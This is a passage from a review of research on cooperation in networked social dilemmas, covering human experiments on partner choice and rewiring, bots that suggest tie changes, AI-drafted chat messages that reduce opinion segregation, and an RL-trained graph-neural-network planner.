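In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023), two agents played 200,000 episodes of ten rounds, with *b* at 2 and *c* at 1. Each agent learned one policy for whether to cooperate and another for whether to keep the tie. When both agents learned both policies from scratch, they ended up defecting, however often they could rewire. The researchers then fixed one agent's tie policy to ostracism, so that it always sought a tie after the other had cooperated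 and broke it after a defection. Both agents still soon learned to defect, and breaking the tie was then no punishment because a tie between two defectors is worth nothing.

Results changed when one agent always cooperated. Without rewiring, or with rewiring only every second round, the other agent learned to exploit it. With rewiring every round, the cooperative agent learned to be selective, seeking a tie 63% of the time after the other had cooperated and 40% after it had defected. Mutual cooperation dipped partway through training and then recovered. An agent that copied the other's last move led to cooperation in most runs even without rewiring. Ostracism seems to protect cooperation that already exists. The coordination game is similar, since cooperating there is beneficial only once enough people cooperate.

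With only two agents, a defector who loses a partner has nobody else to exploit. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a large population in which agents draw new partners at random and stay with a partner only if both cooperated. Over two rounds, learning moves towards cooperation only if *b* times the variance in agents' cooperation rates exceeds 2*c*. If everyone cooperates equally often, the variance is zero and the condition fails, because a defector's new partner is as likely to cooperate as the old one. The variance of rates between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so *b*/*c* must exceed 8, though longer episodes make the condition easier to meet. A ratio of 2 is therefore too low over two rounds. Keeping only pairs of defectors together works just as well over two rounds, since it leaves a defector stuck with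 another defector.

Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, simulated 50,000 agents with an average of four ties each. All the agents learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action. A cooperator with a defecting neighbour could cut the tie and look for another agent that behaved more like itself. When agents could do this every round, more than 90% of actions were cooperative in most of the milder dilemmas. Cooperation dropped sharply when they could rewire only every 100 rounds. When they could rewire only every 10,000 rounds, it partly recovered in mild dilemmas. Weng and Lee suggest that fast rewiring lets agents escape exploitation and slow rewiring gives them time to build good relationships, while intermediate speeds allow neither.

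Their setting is easier than the laboratory game because agents can treat each neighbour differently, and so can punish one defector without harming anyone else, and because the payoffs favour cooperation more. In the notation used here, cooperation stayed above 90% down to a *b/c* of about 6.6, and the simulations did not test ratios below about 4.3. Agents also did not need to learn when to cut ties with a neighbour. At a ratio of 6.6, agents that cut ties at random but always looked for a cooperator as a replacement came close to full cooperation when they could rewire every round.

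### Programmed agents among people

Two recent models keep every tie fixed and add programmed agents to a group of simulated people to change only how those people behave. These models are useful to compare with network bots, which also suggest ties.

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models agents placed at random positions in a fixed network. A neighbour gains and loses nothing from a "neutral" agent. From a reciprocating agent, a cooperator receives *b* − *c*, as in mutual cooperation, and a defector receives nothing. When each position has four ties and *b/c* is 2, cooperation requires reciprocating agents in more than a third of the positions, or neutral agents in more than two thirds.

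Neutral agents help because they take up places that people would otherwise fill. If a share *p* of positions hold neutral agents, the condition for cooperation becomes *b/c* > *k* − *p*(*k* − 1). This is the rule for fixed networks with fewer neighbours, so adding neutral agents has much the same effect as removing ties. With too many agents, people can no longer form clusters or copy one another, and the benefit fades. In simulations with *b/c* = 3.5, cooperation peaked when agents held 40% to 50% of the positions, which is a very large share for any real community. The formulas also assume weak selection. Fu and colleagues ran further simulations with agents based on large language models and again found that an intermediate number worked best.

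Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, compare three policies for agents that replace some of a player's partners in a public goods game. If the agents always contribute, players contribute no more than before. If players control the agents, they evolve to make the agents contribute while defecting themselves. Only agents that mimic the player lower the threshold. In a group of *G* where a share *p* of the player's partners are agents, contributing pays once

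*r* ≥ *G* / [1 + *p*(*G* − 1)].

For a group of five with half of the partners replaced, the threshold falls from 5 to about 1.7, because a player who contributes also gets a share of the agents' matching contributions at no extra cost. Anyone who tried this with real money would have to fund the agents' contributions. In *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a university announcement of the published study, Kish (2026) describes the agents as overriding "natural human greed", but all the players were simulated.

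Given the failure of unconditional contributors, the generosity of Shirado and Christakis's bots should do little by itself to change people's behaviour. Any larger effect should come from the ties the bots suggest.

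## Experiments in which people choose their own partners

At the benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 used in the laboratory, the theory predicts that cooperation will fail on most fixed networks but can succeed if people are allowed to cut ties with defectors. Researchers have tested both predictions on groups of people without AI. Their results are the baseline for an AI planner, which is useful only if a group cooperates more with it than when members choose their own partners.

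### When nobody can change partners

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed 24 online players on one of five fixed networks. Every player had five neighbours, but the networks ranged from four separate cliques of six people to a random network in which few of a player's neighbours were connected to each other. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. The computer increased the contributions and divided them among neighbours. Across 23 games, contributions fell similarly on every network, with no significant difference between networks in any round.

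Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) showed in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that fixed networks can nevertheless sustain cooperation. They arranged players in rings with two, four or six neighbours each, and used benefit-to-cost ratios of 2, 4 and 6. Online, 1,163 players in groups of about 24 played for 15 rounds. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, but kept falling in the other conditions. In a smaller experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours and a ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high on a fixed ring but declined when the computer reshuffled everyone's position each round.

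The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Rand and colleagues calculate that the game Suri and Watts used has an effective ratio of about 2.67, well below its five neighbours per player. The theory also gives the same threshold, about 7.9, for every connected network of 24 people with five ties each, so it predicts that cooperation will decline whatever the network's shape. The players also never saw what their neighbours earned, so they could not copy the most successful ones the way people in the theory do.

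Players on the rings may have kept cooperating simply because they weren't losing money. When the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, the benefit from one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. The evidence for the rule is also fairly weak. Once the analysis controls for the ratio itself, the difference in final-round cooperation is only just significant (p = 0.047). Two earlier experiments met the condition without producing stable cooperation, although one ran each network only once and the other did not explain the payoffs to players.

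The shape of a network may affect cooperation in other games. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018) found in an experiment with 2,675 participants that clustering, the tendency of a person's neighbours to be connected to each other, predicted cooperation in fixed networks but not in changing ones.

### How often ties have to change

Jordan and colleagues analysed data from an experiment in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011). Groups averaged 20 people, and each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, for an average of five rounds. Cooperation declined when networks were fixed or when 10% of pairs could be changed after each round, but remained stable when 30% could be changed. Players tended to drop defectors and form ties with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason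 to cooperate.

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, found no minimum speed that rewiring must exceed to work, although these earlier results had suggested one. Players in groups of 24 each started with five neighbours and played 12 rounds. They chose whom to approach and whom to leave. They could drop a tie alone, but a new tie needed both people's agreement. Depending on the condition, a player could make one, three or five changes at a time, after every round, every third round or every sixth.

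When players could change partners at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then collapsed near the end to the level of a fixed network. One change every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly, and more frequent changes added progressively less.

A group of 20 has 190 possible pairs, so when 10% come up each round, the group makes 19 decisions, or about one per person. That rate was too slow to sustain cooperation in the 2011 experiment, but a third of it was enough in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. They attribute the difference to the freedom to choose partners and the need for mutual consent. Their players also saw everyone's choices for up to the past five rounds, and many had a lot of practice, since 108 people filled all the places in 94 games, an average of about 21 games each.

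In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) returned to randomly picked pairs and one-sided decisions, and tested the whole range of speeds. They ran 90 sessions with 1,529 people, each of whom played once, in groups averaging 17. The ratio was 2 and the game lasted 15 rounds. About 65% of players cooperated at the start in every condition. Cooperation held up best when 70% of pairs came up each round, and did worse at lower and higher speeds.

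Slow rewiring failed to sustain cooperation because ties were scarce early in the game, and players often accepted one with a known defector. They became more selective as they gained neighbours, but this took a long time when few pairs could change their ties each round. When only 10% of pairs could do so, the number of ties did not settle until round nine. Meanwhile, cooperators gained defecting neighbours faster than they lost them, and many started to defect.

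At very high rewiring speeds, defectors reconnect as fast as cooperators can cut ties with them. If every pair comes up each round and the computer randomly picks which person decides, a cooperator decides only half the time. A cooperator who always cuts ties with defectors would still be connected to about half of the defectors who always want a tie. Cooperators shed defectors faster than defectors returned only at speeds between 70% and 90%.

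Mutual consent removes that problem, since a cooperator can refuse a link. This probably explains why Wang and colleagues found no harm from fast rewiring, even in a later version where players could make 23 changes a round. Shirado and colleagues say their results would probably differ under mutual consent. They also put more weight on the existence of a peak than on its exact position.

| Experiment | People per group | Rounds | Tie decisions per person per round | Cooperation |
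|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, 2011 | 20 | 5 on average | 0, about 1 or about 3 | Declined at 0 and 1, stable at 3 |
| Wang and colleagues, original payoffs | 24 | 12 | From one every six rounds to 5 a round | 80–100% until near the end, if changes came at least every third round |
| Shirado and colleagues | 17 | 15 | 0 to 8 | Started at 65%, held up best at about 5.6 |

How useful an AI appears therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Players have little control when a computer offers them a few random pairs each round, so a planner that offers better pairs could help a lot. But cooperation can approach 100% without any planner when people can search for partners themselves and refuse unwanted ones. An improvement over random pairs does not show that a planner would help people who can already choose their partners this way.

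### Punishing defectors or finding cooperators

Changing ties might increase cooperation through ostracism, in which the threat of losing neighbours persuades would-be defectors to cooperate. It might also do so through partner selection, in which cooperators end up connected to each other and stay willing to cooperate, even if no defector changes their behaviour.

Selection mattered more in the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, where only 10% of changes removed a tie. When players could make changes every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of proposals from defectors and rarely dropped those partners afterwards. Assortment arose mostly because cooperators avoided new ties with defectors and defectors were more than twice as likely to approach other defectors as to approach cooperators.

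The payoffs explain this leniency. A cooperator earned 4 points from a tie with another cooperator and lost only 1 from a tie with a defector, so using a change to add a cooperator was worth four times as much as using it to drop a defector. Some groups had formed nearly every possible tie by round four. Even then, cooperators who met defectors late in the game tended to start defecting instead of cutting the tie.

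Wang and colleagues then raised the loss from a defecting neighbour to 5 points and made two defectors lose a point each instead of gaining one. Removals rose to 22% of changes, and in seven of nine trials cooperation exceeded 90% in nine of the twelve rounds. The two games are nearly the same under theory for fixed networks. Rand and colleagues' formula for comparing such games gives an equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.2 for the original payoffs and about 2.4 for the new ones. But when people can change ties, cooperation also depends on whether a bad tie is worse than no tie, and by how much.

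The standard laboratory game falls between these two versions. In it, a cooperator gains as much from adding another cooperator as from dropping a defector, so a planner that mostly suggests one or the other could change what players do.

In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) tested the idea that ostracism works best on selfish people, because they have the most to gain from appearing cooperative. The experiment placed 360 people in groups of 12. A questionnaire, taken about 26 days earlier on average, classified each person as prosocial or egoistic, and groups were all prosocial, all egoistic or half and half. Each group played 12 rounds on a fixed network and 12 on a changing one, with everyone starting with three ties. After each round on the changing network, players could replace a neighbour of their choice with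 a random stranger, whose past behaviour they were not told about.

Being able to change ties raised cooperation among prosocial players but had no statistically significant effect on egoists. In groups with only one type of player, it multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 2.7 for prosocial players and 1.9 for egoists. The increase for egoists might be due to chance, so the experiment leaves open whether ostracism influences them. It does show that prosocial people also need to be able to leave a partner. On fixed networks, one early defection could set off rounds of retaliation between two people who would both have preferred to cooperate. Such cycles were 75% less likely when players could change ties.

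People dropped 41% of neighbours who defected and 15% of those who cooperated. This sorted the mixed groups, even though replacements were random. By the end, prosocial players had gained about half a tie on average and egoists had lost about a third of one. Prosocial players also earned more, and earnings became more unequal than on fixed networks. A planner that speeds up this sorting might therefore increase both cooperation and inequality.

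Unlike the freedom to choose partners, mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015). Players could move around a grid but could not choose whom they played with individually. Groups of cooperators formed for a few rounds, then broke up as those at the edges stopped tolerating defectors.

Most experiments also make rewiring look more valuable than it might otherwise be, because players must treat all their neighbours alike. In the 2018 experiment with 2,675 participants, people who could choose separately for each partner cooperated as much on fixed networks as on changing ones. But a 2017 experiment by Melamed and colleagues also allowed separate choices, and changing ties still helped prosocial players. The two results are hard to reconcile, but either way the standard game probably exaggerates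 how much rewiring would increase cooperation among colleagues or friends, who can treat each person differently.

### What people know about each other

Many experiments show players how a possible new partner has behaved. Any increase in cooperation might then come from reputation, since people behave well so that others will choose them. The 2018 experiment varied reputation and the ability to change ties separately. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports that reputation influenced whom people chose, but only the ability to change ties affected how much they cooperated.

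Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014), in *Know Thy Neighbor*, found that information about potential partners can matter a great deal. Their players started with four neighbours and played 15 rounds. In each round, they could drop one neighbour or ask for a random new one, and new ties needed both people's consent. Before accepting a new tie, a player could find out whether the other person had just cooperated. This information was either free or cost about half, or nearly all, of what a player gains from a tie between two cooperators.

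| Price of information | Cooperation in the last round | Cooperators who looked before accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Free | About 80% | 95% |
| About half the gain | About 55% | Under 80% |
| Nearly all the gain | About 35% | About 60% |

The 55% is an average across groups at the middle price, which ended up either mostly cooperating or mostly defecting. As fewer people checked, defectors could form new ties without being noticed, which made cooperation less worthwhile. The experiment had only 12 runs across the three prices, so the exact figures are uncertain.

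This result may conflict with the 2018 one because players here chose a single action for all their neighbours. An undetected defector then exploits a cooperator until the cooperator drops them or stops cooperating with everyone. When people can choose separately for each partner, as in the 2017 experiment by Melamed and colleagues, a new partner who defects does less damage. This explanation remains a guess, because no single experiment has varied both the price of information and the freedom to treat partners differently.

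If the guess is right, a planner that already knows who cooperates could help by steering people towards good partners, so that nobody has to pay to find out who they are. But more information isn't always better. In an experiment by Nishi and colleagues, groups cooperated less when players could see their neighbours' wealth, even if everyone had started with the same amount.

### How behaviour spreads

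A defector who gains cooperative neighbours may start to cooperate, and a cooperator surrounded by defectors may stop cooperating. Shirado and colleagues fitted curves to estimate how a typical player's chance of making either change depends on their neighbours.

| Share of neighbours who cooperate | Chance that a cooperator defects next round | Chance that a defector cooperates next round |
|---|---|---|
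| None | 89% | 10% |
| Half | 40% | 29% |
| All | 5% | 59% |

Defecting neighbours influence cooperators more than cooperating neighbours influence defectors. At these rates, if everyone's neighbours were a representative sample of the group, cooperation would gradually fall from the initial 65% to about 16%. To prevent this, cooperators need neighbours who are more cooperative than the group as a whole. Connecting defectors to cooperators in the hope of reforming them is also risky, because even a defector whose neighbours all cooperate has a 41% chance of defecting again.

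Curves like these cannot prove that neighbours cause the change, because players had partly chosen their neighbours. To avoid this problem, Suri and Watts added four artificial players to each fixed network, without telling the real players that some neighbours might be programs. The artificial players either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, and each real player had one of them as a neighbour, with a few exceptions on the random network. Generous artificial players raised other people's contributions and selfish ones lowered them. Real people responded to unconditional generosity, unlike the simulated players of Hintze and Adami.

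In another 20 games, Suri and Watts placed the generous players in pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours and others had none. People next to two contributed less than people next to one, apparently because they were tempted to free-ride on so much generosity. People two steps away contributed no more than usual. If this holds more widely, a few reliable cooperators will not spread cooperation through a network, and a planner would have to give each person cooperative neighbours.

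On changing networks, the chance of gaining new partners also influences how people behave. Jordan and colleagues found that defection spread between neighbours in all three versions of the 2011 experiment. Cooperation also spread on fixed networks and when ties changed slowly, but when ties changed quickly it spread only from about the fifth round, once few new ties were forming. Before that, defectors were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues suggest that these players wanted to attract new partners. In support of this, they found that people who had just gained more neighbours paid less attention to how their neighbours behaved.

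Cooperators on these fast-changing networks still responded to defectors by defecting, though they might have done better to cut the tie and keep a good record. One reason may be that they could defect immediately but had to wait for a chance to cut the tie. After each round, 30% of pairs were selected and either person was equally likely to decide, so a player had only a 15% chance of being able to cut a particular tie. A planner could help by offering cooperators the chance to leave a defector before they resort to defecting.

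To time such offers well, a planner would need to predict who is about to change. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, examined whether the time people take to choose could help predict this. The idea comes from a model in which people accumulate evidence for each option until one passes a threshold, so close decisions take longer. Zhu reanalysed the data of Nishi and colleagues, which cover 13,560 decisions by 1,462 people in 80 sessions of ten rounds. Groups averaged 17 people, and 30% of pairs were considered for rewiring after each round.

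Half of the decisions took less than about four seconds, and slower players were more likely to change their behaviour in the next round. Taking about 2.7 times as long to decide was associated with 44% higher odds that a defector would cooperate next, and 24% lower odds that a cooperator would cooperate again. Fast defectors were more willing than slow ones to accept new ties of any kind, while fast cooperators were less willing than slow ones to accept ties with defectors.

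Zhu suggests using such patterns to decide which cooperators and defectors to bring together. For example, slow defectors might be easier to persuade to cooperate, and slow cooperators might be more likely to start defecting. The study did not pair people by decision time, so it is unknown whether doing so would raise cooperation. Players might also change their timing if they knew a system was using it.

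### Strangers in short games

The players in these experiments were mostly anonymous strangers, recruited online and paid small sums. In the online ring experiment, Rand and colleagues paid each player a fixed $3, and players earned an average of 93 cents more from the game. Comparisons with conventional laboratories suggest that low stakes and online recruitment make little difference to how people play such games, but those comparisons don't cover people who know each other.

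Someone who drops a stranger loses only the future payoffs from that tie, and any other cooperator is just as good. Leaving a friend or colleague can mean losing shared history and upsetting other people, and a replacement may be hard to find. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of research on reputation, describes strong ties as both holding groups of cooperators together and making them less tolerant of defectors. Experiments in which every tie is equally strong cannot show the net effect of these influences when a planner suggests breaking a tie.

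The games are also too short to show much about what happens to people who lose their ties. Most last between 10 and 15 rounds, so a player who ends up alone has little time to find new partners and faces no consequences after the session ends. Cooperation collapsed near the end of the games run by Wang and colleagues, which shows that people's expectations about the future also matter. In a lasting community, people may be more careful about their reputation, but they may also hold grudges for longer.

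In these experiments, the computer records exactly who cooperated, and everyone agrees on what counts as cooperation. People's tendency to avoid defectors works well partly because nobody can confuse defectors with cooperators. Outside the laboratory, someone may fail to help because they are ill or busy, or may help in ways that others don't notice. Avoiding apparent defectors would then sometimes cut off people who had done nothing wrong, and the experiments don't estimate how often.

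## Experiments with bots that suggest ties from inside the group

When people can rarely change their ties, cooperators often start defecting before they can leave a defector. Shirado and Christakis tested whether bots placed among the players could prevent this by giving people extra chances to change ties. They also tested which ties the bots should pick.

Between August and November 2018, 1,024 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, played the usual game in 64 groups of 16, with eight groups in each condition. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but players did not know when it would end. They earned an average of $9.50, about ten times as much as in the online ring experiment. About six random pairs were up for change after each round, so a player in a group without bots got to decide on a tie about once every three rounds.

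### One bot for each person

In the first experiment, 16 bots joined each group, except in one control condition. Each bot kept a tie with one person throughout, so everyone had one bot neighbour and, at the start, an average of 4.4 human neighbours. Players did not know that some neighbours were bots, except in an extra condition, where the most successful rule still worked.

In two further control conditions, the bots only played the game, either always cooperating or playing tit-for-tat (cooperating at first and then copying the neighbour's last choice). In the other conditions, the bots always cooperated and also gave their neighbour an extra chance to change a tie with another person, which the neighbour could ignore. Under a random rule, the bot picked that person at random. Under an introduction rule, it offered a new tie with someone who had just cooperated. Under a break rule, it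 offered to end a tie with someone who had just defected. The bots made these offers to both cooperators and defectors.

| What the bots did | Cooperation, first round to last | Change in the odds of cooperating, per round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% to 36.4% | −13% |
| Always cooperated, no offers | Similar decline | −11% |
| Tit-for-tat, no offers | Similar decline | −12% |
| Random offers | 67.2% to 68.1% | −4% |
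| Introductions to cooperators | 69.9% to 31.7% | −12% |
| Breaks with defectors | 60.4% to 79.4% | +9% |

The last column comes from a statistical model of individual choices over all 30 rounds. The odds are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting.

Bots that always cooperated gave each group $1.60 a round, yet cooperation declined almost as fast as without them. Other experiments have found a larger effect, and *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, concludes that such bots can raise cooperation if people don't know about them and the bots are well spread through the network. Both conditions were met here. They were also largely met in the experiment by Suri and Watts, where generous artificial players made up a similar share of each person's neighbours and did raise contributions. That experiment used fixed networks and games of only ten rounds,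 and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

The failure of tit-for-tat bots is consistent with the model of Fu and colleagues, in which reciprocating agents help cooperation on fixed networks only if they occupy a minimum share of positions. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 and 5.4 neighbours per person, their formula gives a minimum of about 39%, whereas bots made up about 18% of each person's neighbours in the experiment.

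Random offers kept cooperation about level from the first round to the last, although the model estimates a slight decline over the rounds as a whole. These offers carried no useful information and only gave people more chances to act on their own preferences. With up to 16 offers from bots and about six from the computer, each person made up to 1.4 decisions a round. In the 2011 experiment by Rand and colleagues, cooperation declined when each person made about one decision a round and held steady when each made about three.

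Introductions did much worse than random offers. Zhu describes them as detrimental to cooperation, which is fair relative to random offers, but the difference from having no bots is too small to show that they did harm.

Only the break rule raised cooperation. It was also the only condition in which cooperators noticeably clustered together, and the only one in which they came to earn more than defectors.

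### Why breaks worked and introductions did not

Cooperating costs more with each extra neighbour. Shirado and Christakis analysed about 20,000 choices and found that people cooperated less when they had more neighbours, and more when a larger number or share of those neighbours cooperated.

A new tie with a cooperator therefore has two opposite effects that nearly cancel out, while a new tie with a defector has only the discouraging effect. The table shows these effects for someone with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate.

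| Change | Neighbours who cooperate | Cost of cooperating | Estimated effect on the chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.25 | |
| Gains a cooperator | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0.30 | Little change |
| Loses a cooperator | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0.20 | Little change |
| Gains a defector | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0.30 | Falls |
| Loses a defector | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0.20 | Rises |

When a bot introduces a defector to a cooperator, the cooperator gains a defecting neighbour and becomes more likely to defect, while the defector's behaviour changes little. The rules of the game make this worse because one person can form a tie alone, so the cooperator cannot refuse it. Introducing two cooperators is harmless, but on these estimates it hardly makes either more cooperative.

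Breaking a tie has the opposite effect. A cooperator who leaves a defector becomes more likely to keep cooperating, while the defector loses a cooperating neighbour but behaves much as before. If two defectors separate, each has one fewer defecting neighbour, so both become more likely to cooperate. This may partly explain why some people who started out defecting changed their behaviour.

Shirado and Christakis compare the breaks to ostracism, which suggests that defectors reform because cooperators leave them. Their estimates support relief from bad neighbours more than punishment as the explanation. But they can't rule out punishment, because players had partly chosen their neighbours, and because the prospect of losing ties could change someone's behaviour before any tie breaks. Defecting also became less profitable than cooperating as the groups sorted themselves, so some players may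 have switched to cooperating to earn more.

### A single bot with a mixed strategy

In the second experiment, Shirado and Christakis added just one bot to each of eight new groups. It had five ties, about as many as an average player, and always cooperated. After each round, it responded to each neighbour's last choice as follows:

1. If the neighbour defected, the bot dropped the tie and formed a new one with a random person who had just cooperated.
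2. If the neighbour cooperated but had defectors among their own neighbours, the bot picked one of those defectors at random and offered the neighbour a chance to end that tie.
3. If the neighbour and all of the neighbour's neighbours cooperated, the bot offered the neighbour a new tie with another cooperator.

This single bot also raised cooperation (p < 0.001) and helped cooperators cluster. In early rounds it mostly changed its own ties, replacing ties to defectors with ties to cooperators. It then turned to suggesting tie changes to other people, and eventually more than half of its actions were introductions.

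The bot's rules stayed fixed during this shift. Step 3 applies more often as defectors become rarer, so the bot makes more introductions once the group is cooperating. In the first experiment, bots offered introductions to everyone from the start, including defectors. The single bot introduced only cooperators to cooperators, and only when the person receiving the offer had no defecting neighbours left. Such a tie gives neither person a defecting neighbour, and together they earn 0.10 a round from it as long as both cooperate.

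In later rounds the bot moved to the edge of the network, probably because people were gaining ties to one another while the bot's number of ties stayed about the same. Shirado and Christakis conclude that, after the bot's early help, people came to maintain cooperative surroundings by themselves. But the researchers did not remove the bot partway through a game, so it is uncertain whether cooperation would have lasted without it.

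The experiment also does not show which part of the strategy mattered. When the bot left a defector for a cooperator, it moved its gift of 0.10 a round as well, which slightly punished the defector and slightly rewarded the cooperator. No condition tested a single bot that switched partners this way without making suggestions, or one that only suggested breaking ties. The comparison groups without bots came from the first experiment, so Shirado and Christakis did not randomly assign people to groups with or without a bot.

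The bot also needed more information than the paper's term "local knowledge" might suggest. To find a random cooperator, it had to know how people outside its own neighbourhood had just behaved. The software could look this up, but a person trying the same strategy in an ordinary group would have to find out some other way.

### How strong the evidence is

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Interdisciplinary Case Study*, describe this as the first intervention they know of to raise cooperation in human groups above its starting level instead of only preserving it. The size of the increase depends partly on chance, because the groups with the break rule happened to start at 60.4%, below the 68.2% average across the 48 groups in the six main conditions. Their final level of 79.4% was 19 points above their own starting level but 11 points above that average.

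Eight groups per condition are enough to show that breaks did better than no bots, since the final rates differ by 43 points. The comparison between breaks and random offers is less certain because the final rates differ by 11 points, and starting rates varied between groups with a standard deviation of about 13. If final rates varied as much, a gap that large between two sets of eight groups would arise by chance a little under 10% of the time.

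The difference between the two rules is much clearer in the statistical model, which uses every round (p < 0.001). But the model allows groups to differ only in their overall level of cooperation, not in how quickly cooperation changes, so it probably overstates the certainty. About 8% of the possible choices are also missing, partly because the software removed players who stopped responding. *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset* (Shirado, 2020) contains the raw data and code for both experiments, so other researchers can check how much these issues matter.

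McKee and colleagues later tested a rule modelled on these bots in new groups. Cooperation in those groups was at 61.2% and still declining when the game ended.

People can also receive less even as the share who cooperate rises, if they have fewer ties. The break rule reduced the number of ties in the early rounds. If 60% of people cooperate and everyone has 4.4 human neighbours, each person receives an average of about 0.26 a round from them. If 80% cooperate but everyone has only three human neighbours, the average is 0.24. The number of ties later recovered, and by the last round it did not differ significantly from that in groups without bots. Over a short game, though, the early losses could offset much of the later gain.

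The groups without bots are a weak baseline because their members had far less control over their ties than the players in Wang and colleagues' study, who kept cooperation high without bots. The break rule may be most useful where people have little control over their ties, or don't notice in time that they should use that control.

### Suggesting words instead of ties

The break rule raised cooperation by sorting people, and Shirado and Christakis warn that tightly knit clusters could also encourage groupthink and echo chambers. *Using Bots to Enhance Human Cooperation*, an undated funding appeal from Christakis's Human Nature Lab at Yale, nevertheless lists political polarisation among the problems that a bot introducing people to each other might help with. The first experiment gives some reason for caution, since introductions that people had not chosen did not increase cooperation.

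Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025, revised 2026) tried a less direct method in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*. Their AI suggested what to say but never whom to talk to, and people decided for themselves whom to stay connected to.

The main experiment had 557 participants from the United States, split into 60 online sessions of usually about nine people. The researchers asked participants for their opinions on seven controversial topics, such as immigration and gun control, and gave each session the topic that divided it most evenly. Participants discussed the topic in chat groups of three or four for four rounds of three minutes. After each round, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. Two people had a tie if they were in the same group.

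The experiment had 20 sessions in each of three conditions. In one, people wrote without help. In the other two, the language model GPT-4o drafted a message for each person whenever somebody in their group posted, and the person could send, edit or ignore it. For "individual" assistance, the model used only the person's own opinion and was instructed to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". For "relational" assistance, it also used the other group members' opinions and was instructed to acknowledge their points and look for common ground while staying true to the person's own view.

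Huq and colleagues measured sorting as the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Assistance | Change in sorting per round, compared with no assistance | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | −0.010 | −0.049 to 0.029 | 0.608 |
| Relational | −0.056 | −0.095 to −0.017 | 0.004 |

With relational assistance, sorting fell by an average of 0.135 over the whole session. With individual assistance, overall sorting did not change significantly, but opinions in different groups moved apart nearly three times as fast as with no assistance. An assistant that helps each person make their own case can therefore widen the gaps between groups, even though it never suggests cutting ties with anyone.

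About a third of people changed groups after each round, with no significant difference between conditions, and only 6.4% ever changed their opinion. Relational assistance therefore worked mainly by changing which groups people ended up in, probably because it made their messages friendlier. Without assistance, people wrote less positive messages when their group disagreed with them more, and relational assistance removed most of this effect. Groups that exchanged many positive messages then tended to become more diverse, although this evidence is weaker (p = 0.043) and correlational.

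This happened even though a quarter of people never used the AI, which wrote 37% of the messages in the relational condition. Those who relied on it most also posted most, so a minority could set much of the tone. People given relational assistance were also more positive in the messages they wrote themselves.

Advice alone did not have the same effect. In May 2026, Huq and colleagues ran another 20 sessions, with 154 people, in which the relational strategy stayed on screen as an instruction. Messages became slightly more positive, but sorting stayed about the same. Drafts seem to help people do something they find hard in the middle of an argument. However, these sessions took place about nine months after the main experiment, so the comparison between advice and drafts is not randomised.

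The two kinds of assistance also differed more than they would in many real products, because the individual version was instructed to avoid compromise. Leaving a chat group of strangers after three minutes has almost no consequences, unlike leaving a workplace or a family.

The experiment suggests that a system meant to increase cooperation could make difficult ties easier to keep instead of breaking them. It did not test whether this would work on defectors. Unlike someone who merely disagrees, a defector in the laboratory game costs each cooperating neighbour 0.05 a round, however politely the two talk.

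## The experiment with a planner trained by reinforcement learning

Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' rules by hand, and the most successful rule helped people leave defectors. McKee and colleagues instead let a program find its own rule by trial and error. The program also raised cooperation, but its rule kept most defectors connected to cooperators.

### How the planner reads a group and learns

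The learned planner is a graph neural network, a type of neural network that processes data about individuals and the connections between them. It starts with numbers describing each player (such as whether they just cooperated), each pair (such as whether they share a tie) and the group as a whole. It then updates each pair's numbers using those of its two players, each player's using those of all the pairs they belong to, and the group's using all the numbers. The planner does this twice, so its calculation for a pair can also reflect the other people those two players interact with.

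The network outputs the probability of recommending a change to each pair. It also outputs a single prediction for the whole group of how much reward is still to come.

The planner has no memory. It receives the current ties and the latest choices, so the ties left by earlier rounds are its only way to distinguish a habitual defector from someone who has defected once.

Training used advantage actor-critic, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The "actor" is the part that makes recommendations, and the "critic" is the part that predicts future reward. After each round, the method compares what happened with what the critic expected. Leaving out any discount for later rewards, the comparison is

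advantage = reward this round + reward predicted from now on − reward predicted before the round.

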